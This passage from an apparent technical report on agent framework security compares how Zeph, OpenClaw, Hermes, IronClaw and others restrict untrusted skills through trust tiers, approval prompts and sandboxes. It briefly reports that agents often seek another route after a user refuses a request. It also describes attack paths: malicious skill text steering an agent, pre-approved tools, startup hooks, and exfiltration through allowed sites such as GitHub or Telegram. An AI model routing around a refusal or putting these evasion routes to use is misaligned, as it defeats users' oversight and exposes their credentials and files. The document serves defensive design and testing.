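One way to do this is to give each untrusted skill its own sub-agent, a second agent that the main one starts for part of a task. The sub-agent has its own context window. If the formatting skill is the only skill in it, the framework can apply that skill's tier to all of the sub-agent's calls without working out what prompted them. The main agent never reads the formatting skill, so it keeps its shell access.

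Zeph has much of what this requires. Each sub-agent gets only the tools, skills and secrets (such as passwords) that someone has explicitly granted it, and the user can approve or deny its requests for secrets. When a user resumes a finished sub-agent, it keeps its full message history and original tools, so resuming does not by itself widen its access. In the example, the formatting sub-agent would need only the text of the release notes and no tools.

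Abadi and Fournet's rules for programs that split into parallel threads apply well to sub-agents. A new thread starts with its parent's current rights. When two threads rejoin, the program keeps only the rights that both had. The first rule would keep a quarantined skill from gaining tools by starting a new agent.

The weak point of sub-agents is the text they return. When the formatting sub-agent finishes, its output may contain instructions from the malicious skill. If the main agent reads that output, the skill has reached the privileged context, and the joining rule, applied strictly, would remove the main agent's shell access.

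A framework can keep the contexts separate by saving the formatted notes straight to a file that the main agent publishes without reading, or by accepting only answers in a narrow format, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list. If a sub-agent returns free text to the main agent, it still limits which tools the skill can use directly, but not what that text can lead the main agent to do.

### Tracking where data came from

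The lowest-tier rule treats the whole conversation as suspect once any part of it is. A more precise method marks each piece of data when the agent reads it and keeps the mark as the data moves. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent should mark sensitive data and block any tool call that would send it to an unauthorized destination. Their example is an agent that reads passwords from a settings file while debugging a program and later includes them in an email. With marks, the agent can still send emails that don't contain the passwords, whereas a tier would have to forbid email altogether to prevent the leak.

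Qu and colleagues also argue that marks must persist across sessions. Otherwise, an agent might save one user's private budget to memory and repeat it to another user the next day.

Marks are hard to maintain when data passes through the model, which may paraphrase a password file or combine it with other text. The defense system CaMeL reduces this difficulty by working out the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, so that untrusted data can't change which tools the agent calls. It then tracks the data flowing between those calls. Qu and colleagues judge that CaMeL fully protects both the choice of actions and the flow of data, but only if the tools themselves are honest. CaMeL also doesn't stop misleading text from distorting the model's judgment, for example when the agent is comparing products.

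Skills fit awkwardly into this scheme because CaMeL keeps outside text from affecting the agent's plan, and people install skills to affect it. Qu and colleagues would let a user delegate authority to outside content, as in "follow this recipe", and would treat the resulting actions as authorized within the scope of that request. Someone still has to define that scope, and a trust tier is a crude but workable way to do so for a skill from a stranger. Tracking could then protect particular files within the scope.

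### Refusing to load a powerful skill later

The methods above restrict an agent after it has read something untrusted. An example policy in Google Cloud's documentation instead prevents such an agent from gaining new powers. It applies to agents that start with a few skills and load others, along with their tools, as needed. If the chat history contains content from incoming email, web pages or uploaded documents, the agent may not load any skill that can send messages or write to outside systems.

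Suppose the agent has read a web page and the model then tries to load a skill called `send_email`. The policy system intercepts the request, finds the web content in the history and blocks the load. The email tool never becomes available in that session, even if the page contained a persuasive reason for using it.

This rule is history-based, because it depends on everything the agent has read, not just what is currently active. It is also much more selective than a tier. An agent that has read a web page keeps its existing tools and can still load skills that cannot send anything out.

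Its main weakness is that it checks the history only when a tool is loaded. If the agent loads `send_email` first and reads the web page afterward, the check has already passed and the tool is available. An administrator would need another rule that checks the history again before each email. The list of untrusted sources also leaves out the text of skills, so an administrator who wanted to guard against a malicious formatting skill would have to add skills from unreviewed publishers to it.

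Administrators write these policies in ordinary language, which makes them easy to adapt but less predictable than a fixed list of tools. The system has to determine whether a skill "can send messages", and the skill's description may not mention that one of its scripts sends them.

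## Confirmed and unconfirmed execution paths: what a user's approval unlocks

Agent frameworks often ask the user to approve a risky tool call before carrying it out. If a quarantined skill is active at the time, the framework's developers have to decide whether the user's approval also lifts the quarantine for that call. Zeph's developers decided that it doesn't, so approval satisfies only the user's own permission policy.

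### Two paths through Zeph's gate

Zeph sends a tool call along the unconfirmed path if nobody has approved it, and along the confirmed path once the user has. Suppose the stock-price skill is trusted and leads the model to write the shell command `rm old-prices.csv`, which deletes a file. On the unconfirmed path, Zeph handles the call in four steps:

1. The gate looks up the effective tier. If the tier is "blocked", the gate refuses every call. If it is "quarantined", the gate refuses MCP tools and everything on the deny list, including the shell.
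2. If the call gets through, the gate looks for the user's rules about that tool. In the default "supervised" mode, a tool without any rules goes straight to step 4.
3. The gate compares the call's main input, in this case the command, with the rules in order. The first rule that matches decides whether to allow the call, refuse it or return "confirmation required". If no rule matches, the result is also "confirmation required".
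4. The gate passes an allowed call to the part of Zeph that carries it out.

The *Security* page of Zeph's documentation lists the commands that need confirmation by default, including those that delete files, force-push to a code repository or drop database tables. The user answers by typing y or N in a terminal or tapping a button in Telegram. If the user approves, the call takes the confirmed path, where the gate skips the policy check because the user has just approved the call, but checks the trust tier again.

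The table shows what the gate does in supervised mode when the user has rules for the shell but none for reading files.

| Tier | Shell command, unconfirmed | Shell command, confirmed | File read, unconfirmed | File read, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Policy decides | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Verified | Policy decides | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Quarantined | Refused | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
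| Blocked | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |

"Allowed" means only that the gate lets the call through. Zeph's file tools, for example, still block reads outside the folders the user has permitted.

Normally the user is never asked about a quarantined skill's shell command, because step 1 refuses the command before the policy can raise a prompt. But if someone edits a trusted skill while a prompt is waiting for an answer, Zeph may move the skill to quarantine, and the second tier check then blocks the command even if the user approves it. The check also limits the damage from programming mistakes. The gate relies on the rest of the program to send only approved calls down the confirmed path, so a bug that sent unapproved calls that way would bypass the user's rules, including those that refuse a command outright, but not the quarantine.

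Quarantine also applies at the "full" autonomy level in Zeph (2026), where the permission policy allows every call, even those that the user's rules would refuse in supervised mode. The gate checks the tier before the policy, so a quarantined skill still can't use the shell. At the "read-only" level, the policy permits fetching web pages but not changing files. A quarantined skill can't use the web tools there either, because both the tier and the policy have to permit a call.

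In an early version of Zeph, the user had to confirm calls to any tool without rules, including when a quarantined skill had the agent read a file. The developers dropped this default because they had designed the policy for the shell, and the confirmation prompts were interfering with other tools. Zeph's default rules are also fairly permissive about the shell itself. A command such as `bash setup.sh` matches none of the patterns that require confirmation, so a trusted skill could run its setup script without the user's confirmation.

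### Calls without a tool name

During quarantine, the gate also refuses every call in Zeph's older text format, which has no tool name to compare with the deny list. A user's approval doesn't change this, because the approved text still has no tool name.

The early version refused text blocks only for blocked skills. A quarantined skill that couldn't call `bash` by name could therefore have led the model to write the same command as a text block, and the gate would have let it through. Refusing every text block prevents this but also rejects harmless requests. A model that could use only the older format would lose all its tools, including file reading, while a quarantined skill was active.

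### How carefully people read approval prompts

Whether approval should do more than it does in Zeph depends on how much attention people pay when they give it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably harmless, and users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything they see.

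Anthropic also paid for a controlled study with 1,053 professional testers. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a separate classifier reviews each call in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

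These numbers come from a company explaining why it made auto mode the default. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that constant prompts don't lead to safe behavior, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

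People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which studied actions that went beyond what a task required. Participants who answered ordinary prompts approved 96 of 238 such actions (40%). They may have been more alert because each of them faced seven of these actions, whereas Anthropic's testers faced only one among routine prompts. Participants who had written their own permission rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were prompted about. They were prompted only about actions their rules had left open, so the study can't establish whether writing rules made them less careful. Among the first 94 participants, though, those with their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those with ordinary prompts.

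Scrutiny also seems to decline over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked at people who review code written by AI agents, which is a different task from answering permission prompts. Reviewers of code from GitHub's Copilot became more likely to approve it over time, by 9.1 percentage points. Better code could explain part of the rise. However, among people who reviewed the work of several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Codex and Devin, which suggests that the reviewers themselves had changed. (It fell for a fourth agent, Cursor, but on very little data.)

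Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describe the same habit of clicking through familiar prompts, sometimes skipping the review when short of time. The study warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may only reflect fatigue or a need to keep working.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever is in the script to run.

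Users can supervise an agent just as closely when it asks for approval less often. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may be watching the work as a whole instead of judging each command.

### Whether approval should override quarantine

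The evidence on fatigue is the best argument for Zeph's rule. If approval could lift quarantine and users behaved like Anthropic's testers, about 86% of dangerous commands would go through. Users are also poorly placed to judge a command, because the model wrote it under the influence of a stranger's instructions, and a malicious author can give a harmful script a dull name like `setup.sh`. To unlock the shell in Zeph, the user has to promote the skill, a separate decision they can make after reading the files and while no task is on hold.

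Refusing one command may also achieve little if the agent's tools stay available. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents often look for another way to finish a task after a user turns down a request. A user who refuses a download through the shell might next see a request to fetch the same file with a web tool, whereas quarantine withholds both tools.

Promotion, however, grants much more than a single approval would. If the stock-price skill needs to run one harmless command once, Zeph's rule lets the user allow it only by giving the skill every tool, in this session and all later ones. Most skills are harmless, so many users will face this choice, and some will promote a skill they would otherwise have kept in quarantine. Approving only the single command would expose them to less risk.

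In some frameworks, approval unlocks most actions but can't override a few limits. Hermes refuses certain catastrophic commands, such as erasing the entire file system, even if the user has chosen to always allow them. If someone needs such a command, Nous Research's *Security* advises running it outside the agent. Claude Code's auto mode has a similar rule against sending code or secrets to outsiders. To do this, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

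While a skill is in quarantine, the user can also copy the one command they need into a terminal and run it by hand, without changing the skill's tier. This takes more effort than clicking a button, which gives the user a reason to read the command first. But it isn't safe for people who can't judge what they are pasting, and the fake "Yahoo Finance" skill on ClawHub depended on such people.

Zeph's rule seems the better default for the shell, because one approved command can start a script the user has never read. Letting a user's approval override quarantine is easier to defend when the confirmation prompt can show everything the call will do, as with fetching a page from a short, recognizable web address.

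### Metere's four verification levels

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, by Alfredo Metere, lets approval unlock much more. Metere argues that if a framework asks about every irreversible action of every skill, users will end up approving everything. The paper proposes checking skills before anyone uses them, then asking fewer questions about those that pass.

The scheme separates reversible actions from irreversible ones. An action is reversible if the framework can undo it without outside help, for example by holding a file change in memory before committing it. Sending an email, making a payment and deleting a file from someone else's server are irreversible. Reversible actions need no approval at any verification level. Whether an irreversible action needs approval depends on the skill's verification level and on whether the skill declared the action in its manifest, a signed list of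 what the skill needs to do.

| Level | Evidence | Declared irreversible actions | Undeclared irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | Ask | Ask |
| Declared | An authorized person has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its manifest | Allow and log | Ask |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents that try to do damage | Allow and log, but end the session if the log doesn't match what happened | Ask |
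| Formal | A computer can also check a proof that the skill stays within its manifest | Same as tested | Ask |

The framework has four trust levels but only two rules for when to ask the user. It asks before every irreversible action if the skill is unverified, and otherwise only before irreversible actions the skill didn't declare. The biggest reduction in prompts therefore comes at the "declared" level, where the evidence is one person's word, so a careless reviewer could remove as many prompts as a mathematical proof would. Metere limits this risk by restricting who may vouch for a skill, and the framework can't raise a skill's level during a session.

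The stock-price skill would start as unverified. If its setup script counts as irreversible, which seems likely because the framework can't undo what the script does, the framework would ask the user whether to run it. Zeph would refuse to run the same script in quarantine, even with the user's approval. Metere's paper is inconsistent about undeclared actions. In one passage, the framework refuses any action missing from the manifest, but the rules for the levels send such actions to a person. The stricter version would be closer to Zeph's, because a formatting skill that never declared email could not send any, even if the user approved it.

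The framework sends each request to a decision-maker that the operator chose in advance, which can be a human, a file of fixed rules, a remote service or a setting that refuses everything. If a human doesn't answer in time, the framework refuses by default. Metere also rules out any switch that would turn off the approval step, so an operator under pressure can't disable it.

Metere tested one part of the scheme, a check that compares the log of approved actions with the changes that took place. In 27,000 simulated runs, the check raised no false alarms. It caught every fault the test deliberately introduced, including changes that bypassed approval and log entries for changes that never happened. The framework approved every request automatically in these runs, so although the results support the log check, they don't show that the four levels reduce the number of prompts or that people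 judge the remaining ones more carefully.

### Tying an approval to one command

An approval is useful only if the framework then runs what the user approved. There is often a delay before the user answers, and the command could change in the meantime. Even an unchanged command can have a different effect if it runs in a different folder. `rm -r build` might delete temporary files in one folder and a month of work in another.

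For commands on a paired computer, OpenClaw prepares and stores a plan for the run when it creates the approval request. Once the user approves, OpenClaw uses the stored plan. If the software that requested the run has since changed the command, working folder or session details, OpenClaw rejects the request.

Scripts need a further check, because the command `python3 fetch_prices.py` can stay the same while the file changes. Where it can, OpenClaw also ties the approval to a specific local file. If it can't identify exactly one such file, it refuses to run the command even with approval. This will block some legitimate commands, but OpenClaw can't guarantee that they would run the script the user approved.

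Binding an approval this way doesn't help the user understand what they approve. Someone who never opened `fetch_prices.py` will get the script they agreed to but may still be surprised by what it does. The script might also load other files or download more code, which the approval doesn't cover.

When Zeph's gate returns "confirmation required", it attaches only the call's main input, such as the command, file path or web address. For a tool that writes a file, this could show the user the file's location but not its new contents. The gate also keeps no copy of the call to compare with the approved version, so another part of the program would have to make any such comparison. Metere's check on the log has a similar gap because it considers only the type of action and its target. If a user approves adding one line to a file and the agent adds a different line to the same file, the log and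 the file still match under this check.

When Hermes detects a dangerous command, it lets the user choose "once", "session" or "always". "Once" covers a single call. If the prompt expires, by default after five minutes, Hermes refuses the command, and a later attempt needs a new approval. "Session" and "always" cover a pattern instead of one exact command, so a user who picks "always" to delete one old project may permanently approve a whole class of deletions.

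Permanent approvals are also hard to take back. If a user removes a pattern from the list while Hermes is running, the approval can stay in effect until Hermes next saves the list or restarts. The list also applies to scheduled jobs, which run with no one present. These jobs normally can't run dangerous commands, but they can run those that match a pattern the user earlier approved with "always".

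Hermes can also search the user's past approvals and suggest commands to add to the permanent list. This reduces approval prompts, but users may approve a command often out of habit rather than preference. Nous Research reduces this risk by excluding destructive commands from the suggestions, however often the user has approved them, and by leaving the final choice to the user.

### Calls that run without a question

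OpenClaw's HTTP route for calling single tools runs a tool without adding an approval prompt to each call, provided the caller has valid credentials and the tool rules permit the tool. The documentation describes shell approvals as guardrails for the operator, not as a separate layer of authorization. This route therefore relies on its deny list for the protection a user might expect from approval prompts.

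This became a security problem in early 2026, when the list did not yet cover the tools for starting and messaging agent sessions. GitLab's database entry of March 2 describes a second flaw that could combine with the first. Programs that connected to OpenClaw through ACP, a protocol that lets code editors and other software work with agents, could automatically approve requests to use risky tools. The prompts meant to slow down an intruder might therefore never have reached a person. The entry rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10. OpenClaw fixed both flaws in version 2026.2.14.

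Ordinary settings can have a similar effect. OpenClaw's agents can request lasting changes to its configuration through a special tool. Under the default "Full Access" setting, OpenClaw makes permitted changes without asking, and only more restricted sessions need a person's approval. A paired computer can also run commands with full access and without asking for approval, which OpenClaw's documentation treats as expected behavior for a trusted operator.

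Many users turn off approval prompts. In Anthropic's data, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for the shell, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written their own rule to allow certain shell commands. These rules were often far broader than they looked. For example, a rule that allows any Python command allows almost anything, because a Python program can do whatever the shell can.

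Automatic approval can also weaken protections based on an extension's origin if they rely on asking the user. When a Hermes user turns on "YOLO mode", which approves commands automatically, Hermes also skips the prompt before an untrusted MCP server writes data, so the "untrusted" label no longer restricts the server. Zeph's quarantine doesn't have this weakness because it refuses the call instead of asking for approval.

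Hermes has more cautious defaults for sessions without a user. In scheduled jobs and most sessions that other software starts, it refuses dangerous commands immediately because no one is there to answer a prompt. Users can change this to automatic approval. When a user is present, the default "smart" mode uses a language model to approve dangerous commands it rates as low-risk, refuse those it rates as truly dangerous and pass uncertain cases to the user. This should reduce fatigue, since users see fewer prompts and those they see are more likely to matter. But it also means the model decides whether a person ever sees a stranger's command.

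### Skills that pre-approve their own tools

A skill's author can sometimes approve a tool in the user's place by listing it in the optional `allowed-tools` field of SKILL.md. If the stock-price skill lists the shell there, its setup script may run without a prompt. The permission then comes from the skill's author, whom the prompt was supposed to guard against.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, audited the source code of 11 open-source agents to find out how they treat text from skills. None could distinguish tool inputs supplied by a skill from those supplied by the user. Three checked shell commands against lists of dangerous patterns, but applied the same patterns wherever the command came from.

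In the three cases where an agent did take account of a skill's involvement, it used the information to grant permission:

- Qwen Code copies the entries in a skill's "allowed-tools" field directly into the session's list of automatic approvals.
- OpenClaw has a setting that automatically trusts programs bundled with an installed skill, so they run without a question.
- Pochi classes loading a skill as a read-only action and approves it automatically, although the loaded text can go on to direct the agent's other tools.

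This is the reverse of a trust tier, which uses provenance to take tools away. The audit did not include Zeph or IronClaw, so the pattern isn't universal, but OpenClaw and several other agents in the sample are very popular. Stricter approval settings help only partly, since Wang and colleagues could still exploit 31 of the 89 flaws those settings should have covered.

Developers allow pre-approval for convenience. A user who installs a deployment skill knows it will need the shell, and asking about each command would add to the fatigue that makes prompts ineffective. Pre-approval is reasonable for a skill the user has reviewed and promoted. For a skill from a stranger, the pre-approval field should have no effect until the skill reaches a higher tier.

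While Claude Code's auto mode is on, it already suspends users' own rules if they are broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as a rule that allows all Python commands, and has the classifier judge those calls instead. There is even less reason to automatically honor an equally broad approval that came with a download.

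## Code the tool gate cannot see: plugins, bundled scripts and sandboxes

A trust tier works by checking tool calls, so it can't restrict what an extension does without one. The framework checks the shell command that launches the stock-price skill's setup script, but the script can then read files and open network connections through the operating system without another tool call. Some extensions run without any tool call, because the framework loads their code itself.

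A text-only skill is the easiest kind to restrict. It normally has no effect until the model acts on it, and the model can act only through tools, so the gate can check every action. The gate checks a script in the skill's folder only once, when the script starts, and may never check a plugin that runs inside the framework.

### What a script can do once it starts

Outside a sandbox, a script normally runs with all the rights of the user's account. Zeph's quarantine blocks shell access, so a quarantined skill's script never starts. Once the user promotes the skill, its tier no longer limits what the script can do.

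Hermes Agent has several protections that apply to its own tools but not to scripts or shell commands, as Nous Research acknowledges:

- The file-writing tools refuse to change stored keys and passwords. A shell command can read or overwrite the same files, because it runs under the same account.
- The tool for extracting web pages refuses addresses on the user's private network by default. The command-line program `curl` can open them.
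- Hermes searches shell commands for dangerous patterns, such as deleting a whole folder. A Python script can delete the folder with Python's own functions, which Hermes doesn't compare with those patterns.

Hermes partly makes up for the last gap when the model uses its code execution tool. If the user is on a messaging app, Hermes asks for approval of the whole script before running it. In a local session, it usually skips this step if the user typed the request and is there to answer prompts. For real containment, Nous Research recommends operating-system permissions and an isolated environment with limited access to files, credentials and the network.

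MCP servers that run on the user's computer raise a similar problem. The gate can refuse every call to a server, as Zeph does during quarantine, but the server is a separate program that is already running. Hermes withholds most environment variables (settings that often contain keys) from these servers, but this doesn't stop them from reading key files on disk.

### Plugins inside the framework's own process

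OpenClaw loads its native plugins into its gateway program. According to OpenClaw's *Plugin internals*, these plugins have no sandbox, and a malicious one can run any code inside OpenClaw. A plugin can add tools, handle network traffic and run background services. Because it shares a process with the rest of OpenClaw, it could presumably also read the agent's credentials or disable the code that checks tool calls. Withholding tools from the model would not restrict the plugin, so OpenClaw tells users to treat plugins as trusted code. GitLab's security notice *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026) extends this trust to any commands a plugin runs.

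The user's protection therefore depends on what happens before the plugin loads. Until version 2026.3.12, OpenClaw automatically loaded plugins from a project's folder without checking that the user trusted them. OSV's *CVE-2026-32920* (2026), which rates the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10, reports that an attacker could hide a plugin in a code repository and run code on the computers of people who had copied the repository. A trust tier based on tool calls would not have helped, because the attack didn't need a tool call.

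OpenClaw now warns users before they install a plugin from a new outside source, such as a git repository, and companies can add their own check to every installation. But it treats ClawHub as a trusted source, despite the marketplace's record of malicious skills. Installing or updating a plugin can also run code, so inspecting a plugin after installing it may be too late.

One weakness of OpenClaw's plugin allow list is that it checks a plugin's name but not its provenance. If a plugin in the project folder has the same name as one that comes with OpenClaw, it replaces the original once the user enables it. This helps developers test changes, but it means that allowing a plugin by name doesn't guarantee which code will run.

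Some packages that users install as plugins are safer. OpenClaw treats compatible "bundles" as content, mostly skills, and doesn't load their code into the gateway. A trust tier could therefore restrict a bundle as it would any other skill.

Hermes requires the user's permission for most plugins but not for gateway hooks, small programs that respond to events. When its gateway starts, Hermes loads every valid hook in a particular folder and gives it the gateway's privileges. Nous Research argues that anyone who can write to that folder could already run code by editing the user's settings. But the agent's file tools, which block changes to some folders, don't block changes to this one. A malicious skill could have the agent save a hook there, and its code would run the next time the gateway started. This is another reason for quarantine to withhold file-writing tools.

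A framework can give plugins less power than this. clawpatrol, a gateway program that checks its plugins' network connections, runs plugins in a sandbox unless they declare that they need full access to the computer, in which case they stay disabled until the operator approves them. For ordinary plugins, it records which network destinations the first version requests and blocks any upgrade that requests additional ones. This guards against a plugin that turns malicious later, but not against one that requests the attacker's server from the start.

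### OpenClaw's sandbox

A sandbox can limit code that never makes a tool call, because the operating system or another program enforces the limits while the code runs. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* explains that tool rules control which tools an agent has, while the sandbox controls where those tools run.

OpenClaw's standard sandbox is a Docker container, which uses features of the operating system to give programs their own separate files, processes and network. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes its default settings. The container has no network access, the system files in it are read-only, and programs inside it don't receive the environment variables of the user's computer. The user chooses how much of the agent's workspace, the folder where it does its work, the container can reach:

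| Workspace mode | What the agent's tools can reach |
|---|---|
| `none` (default) | A separate sandbox folder, but not the agent's workspace |
| `ro` | The agent's workspace, read-only |
| `rw` | The agent's workspace, with permission to change files |

Users can share additional folders with the container, but OpenClaw blocks some of them. The blocked paths include system folders such as `/etc`, folders that usually hold credentials, such as `.ssh` and `.aws`, and the connection that controls Docker, which a program could use to take over the whole computer. OpenClaw follows links before it checks a path, so a link with a harmless name can't expose a blocked folder.

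Under the default settings, a malicious setup script could not read the user's saved passwords or send anything to its author. But a legitimate stock-price skill could not download its helper program or fetch prices, so the user might turn on the network. The network setting selects a Docker network rather than a list of permitted sites, so a malicious script might then be able to contact any server on the internet. In `rw` mode, the script could also send out the files in the workspace, or change a program there that the user later runs outside the sandbox.

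The sandbox has other gaps even without a network. The gateway and the plugins running in it stay outside the sandbox. OpenClaw's "elevated" mode runs shell commands outside the sandbox and isn't limited to a particular skill, so a user who turns it on for one skill may also let another skill's commands run there. By default, all of an agent's sandboxed sessions share one container, so a script could leave files for a later session. A separate container for each session would be safer for trying unfamiliar skills.

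OpenClaw warns that its sandbox is not a perfect security boundary. Companies can make the sandbox compulsory for certain users. Elevated mode then can't bypass it, and OpenClaw won't run commands if it can't create the sandbox. A framework could apply the same rule to low-tier skills.

### IronClaw's WebAssembly tools

IronClaw runs untrusted tools as WebAssembly programs, which can affect the outside world only through functions that the surrounding software provides. An early version of IronClaw provided six such functions. A tool could write to a log and check the time without special permission. With permission, it could also read workspace files, make web requests, call other tools and check whether a particular secret existed.

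Suppose the stock-price skill's author had instead written a WebAssembly tool that fetches prices. According to IronClaw, a web request goes through these steps:

1. The tool asks IronClaw to make the request.
2. IronClaw compares the site, the path on that site and the type of request with the tool's list of permissions. If the list is empty or nothing on it matches, IronClaw refuses.
3. IronClaw scans the request for secrets.
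4. If the price service needs a key, IronClaw decrypts the user's key and adds it to the request.
5. IronClaw sends the request, scans the response for secrets and passes it to the tool.

The tool never receives the key, so it can't copy it. IronClaw also starts a fresh copy of the tool for each run, limits it to about a second of processor time and 10 MB of memory, and stops it after 30 seconds.

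These limits are much more precise than OpenClaw's network setting, but they depend on the permissions file that comes with the tool. A malicious author could list their own server, so someone has to review the file before enabling the tool.

A tool can also misuse a key it can't see. In one of IronClaw's examples, a tool is allowed to send both read and write requests to GitHub, and IronClaw adds the user's GitHub token to them. A malicious tool with these permissions could publish private text in a public repository. The secret scanner looks for known secrets and recognizable patterns, so it would probably miss an ordinary private document. Limiting the tool to reading from a single path would leave much less room for abuse, though even a read request can carry some data in its URL.

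The same example lets the tool call IronClaw's built-in web and file-reading tools. It could use them to reach sites that aren't on its own list, so a reviewer also needs to check what each permitted tool can do.

### Permitted sites as a way out

Most skills come with Python or shell scripts, not WebAssembly tools. IronClaw can run ordinary programs in a Docker container with a read-only system and a non-administrator account. The container's web traffic goes through a proxy that forwards requests only to permitted sites. By default, these include language model providers, GitHub, GitLab, and public package directories such as PyPI and npm.

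An attacker could open a GitHub account, put its login details in a malicious script, and have the script upload the user's files there. The proxy passes encrypted connections through without decrypting them, so it can check that the script is contacting GitHub but not which repository it is using or what it is sending. Harmful code can also come in through a permitted site, since attackers publish malicious packages on PyPI.

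NVIDIA's NemoClaw, a security add-on for OpenClaw, has a similar weakness. Its default list of allowed sites includes GitHub, npm and the messaging service Telegram, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026). Other sites need the operator's approval. The list would stop a simple script that sends passwords to an unknown server, but an attacker who knew the list could try to send them through Telegram.

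Developers include these sites because many programming tasks would fail without them. A separate list for each skill would be safer than one list for the whole sandbox. For example, the stock-price skill needs to reach one price service and has no reason to contact GitHub once its helper program is installed.

### Containers in Hermes

Hermes can run its terminal in a Docker container or on several cloud services that isolate programs. Its Docker settings remove most administrator privileges and limit processor use, memory and the number of processes. Nous Research lists no security setting that restricts network access, whereas OpenClaw's containers have no network access by default.

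Hermes also skips its checks for dangerous commands inside a container, because the container is meant to protect the user's computer. That reasoning makes sense for a command that deletes files, since it can damage only what the container can reach, but it is much weaker for a command that sends data out. The skipped checks include the one for commands that upload a password or key. Hermes still applies the user's own list of forbidden commands.

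The container doesn't necessarily keep credentials from the skill. SKILL.md can list the environment variables a skill needs, and when Hermes loads the skill, it automatically forwards any of them that the user has set, even into a Docker container. A skill can also request credential files, such as a Google account token. Hermes makes these files read-only in Docker, so the skill can't change them but can still copy them.

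A malicious skill could therefore request a valuable key and send it to an attacker with one script, and Hermes would not show an approval prompt. Hermes does not forward its most sensitive keys, such as those for its model providers, and its scanner checks for suspicious requests before installation. But the skill's author still chooses which of the user's other keys enter the container. For an untrusted skill, the user should have to approve each key, or the framework should keep the key outside the container and add it to the skill's requests there, as IronClaw does.

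### Sandboxes are usually off

Wang and colleagues tested 11 open-source agents, including OpenClaw and Hermes, with TrustProbe, their tool for finding security flaws. None of the agents turned on a sandbox by default, with the partial exception of DB-GPT, which runs code in WebAssembly isolation. The researchers add that most people use the agents with these defaults.

Turning on a sandbox doesn't always isolate every session. OpenClaw's `non-main` mode sandboxes group chats and other secondary sessions but runs the agent's main session directly on the user's computer, so a new skill tried there isn't isolated.

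NemoClaw takes the opposite approach and sets up its sandbox during installation. NVIDIA's *Which Tool Automatically Configures Security Policies for a Persistent OpenClaw Deployment?* (2026) lists the Linux features the sandbox uses to restrict a program's access to files, system functions and the network. IronClaw has a setting that gives its newer version access to the user's computer, but the user must explicitly confirm it. Isolation is the default in both designs, so a user who does nothing still has some protection.

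### Which tiers need a sandbox

A tier needs a sandbox if it permits any tool that can start a program. This is a better test than whether the skill includes scripts, because instructions alone can lead to a harmful download, as they did in the fake "Yahoo Finance" skill.

Quarantine can work without a sandbox if it withholds the shell and every other way to run code. Restricting which paths a skill can read would still help where the tier permits file reading, as Zeph's does. A sandbox could let users run one script from a skill without promoting the skill. The framework could run the script in a temporary container with no network, no credentials and only the files it needs. That would suit a skill that formats documents, but the stock-price skill would also need access to its price service.

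The verified tier needs a sandbox most, because in Zeph a verified skill can use the shell even if nobody has reviewed it. A sandbox is less urgent for trusted skills that a user has carefully reviewed, but it can still contain an honest mistake or a download that the reviewer never saw. The limits can be looser at this level. IronClaw, for example, may give more trusted WebAssembly tools extra processor time or permissions.

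In-process plugins don't fit into these tiers. Neither a tool list nor a tool sandbox restricts a plugin that runs in the gateway, so a framework should not load one from an untrusted source. Someone who wants to try such a plugin can run the entire framework in a container or on a separate computer, which OpenClaw supports. The plugin would still control everything in that installation, including any chat accounts and model keys, so the installation should have its own accounts with nothing of value on them.

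## How well the restrictions hold in tests

Tests suggest that restrictions usually work when the framework checks them, but that frameworks leave many operations unchecked. The most detailed study looked at approval settings, not trust tiers, but both depend on a check between the model's tool call and the operation, so they often share the same gaps.

### What TrustProbe found

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues used TrustProbe to search 11 open-source agents for ways in which a skill's text could control a sensitive operation. Every agent ran on the same model, deepseek-v4-flash, so the differences between agents should come mainly from the frameworks. The search has four steps:

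1. TrustProbe analyzes the agent's source code and lists the call paths (chains of functions) that end in a sensitive operation, such as starting a program or opening a file. It found 1,566 paths in the 11 agents.
2. For each path, a language model writes a skill with a plausible task that should lead the agent down that path. The skill contains a canary, a marker that appears nowhere else.
3. The agent runs the skill in a fresh session while TrustProbe records the sensitive operations and their inputs.
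4. If the attempt fails, TrustProbe revises the skill and tries again. Paths that end in the same function share a limit of eight rounds or 15 minutes.

The researchers count a path as a vulnerability only if the agent performs the operation, the canary turns up in the operation's inputs, and the recorded calls follow the path from step 1. They must also observe harm, such as a dummy secret appearing in the conversation, a changed test file, or a request arriving at a server they control. They count each path once.

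They verified 104 vulnerabilities by this standard, with at least one in every agent. Of these, 49 let a skill's text control a command, 27 exposed files, 22 allowed changes to files, five allowed network requests and one allowed code injection.

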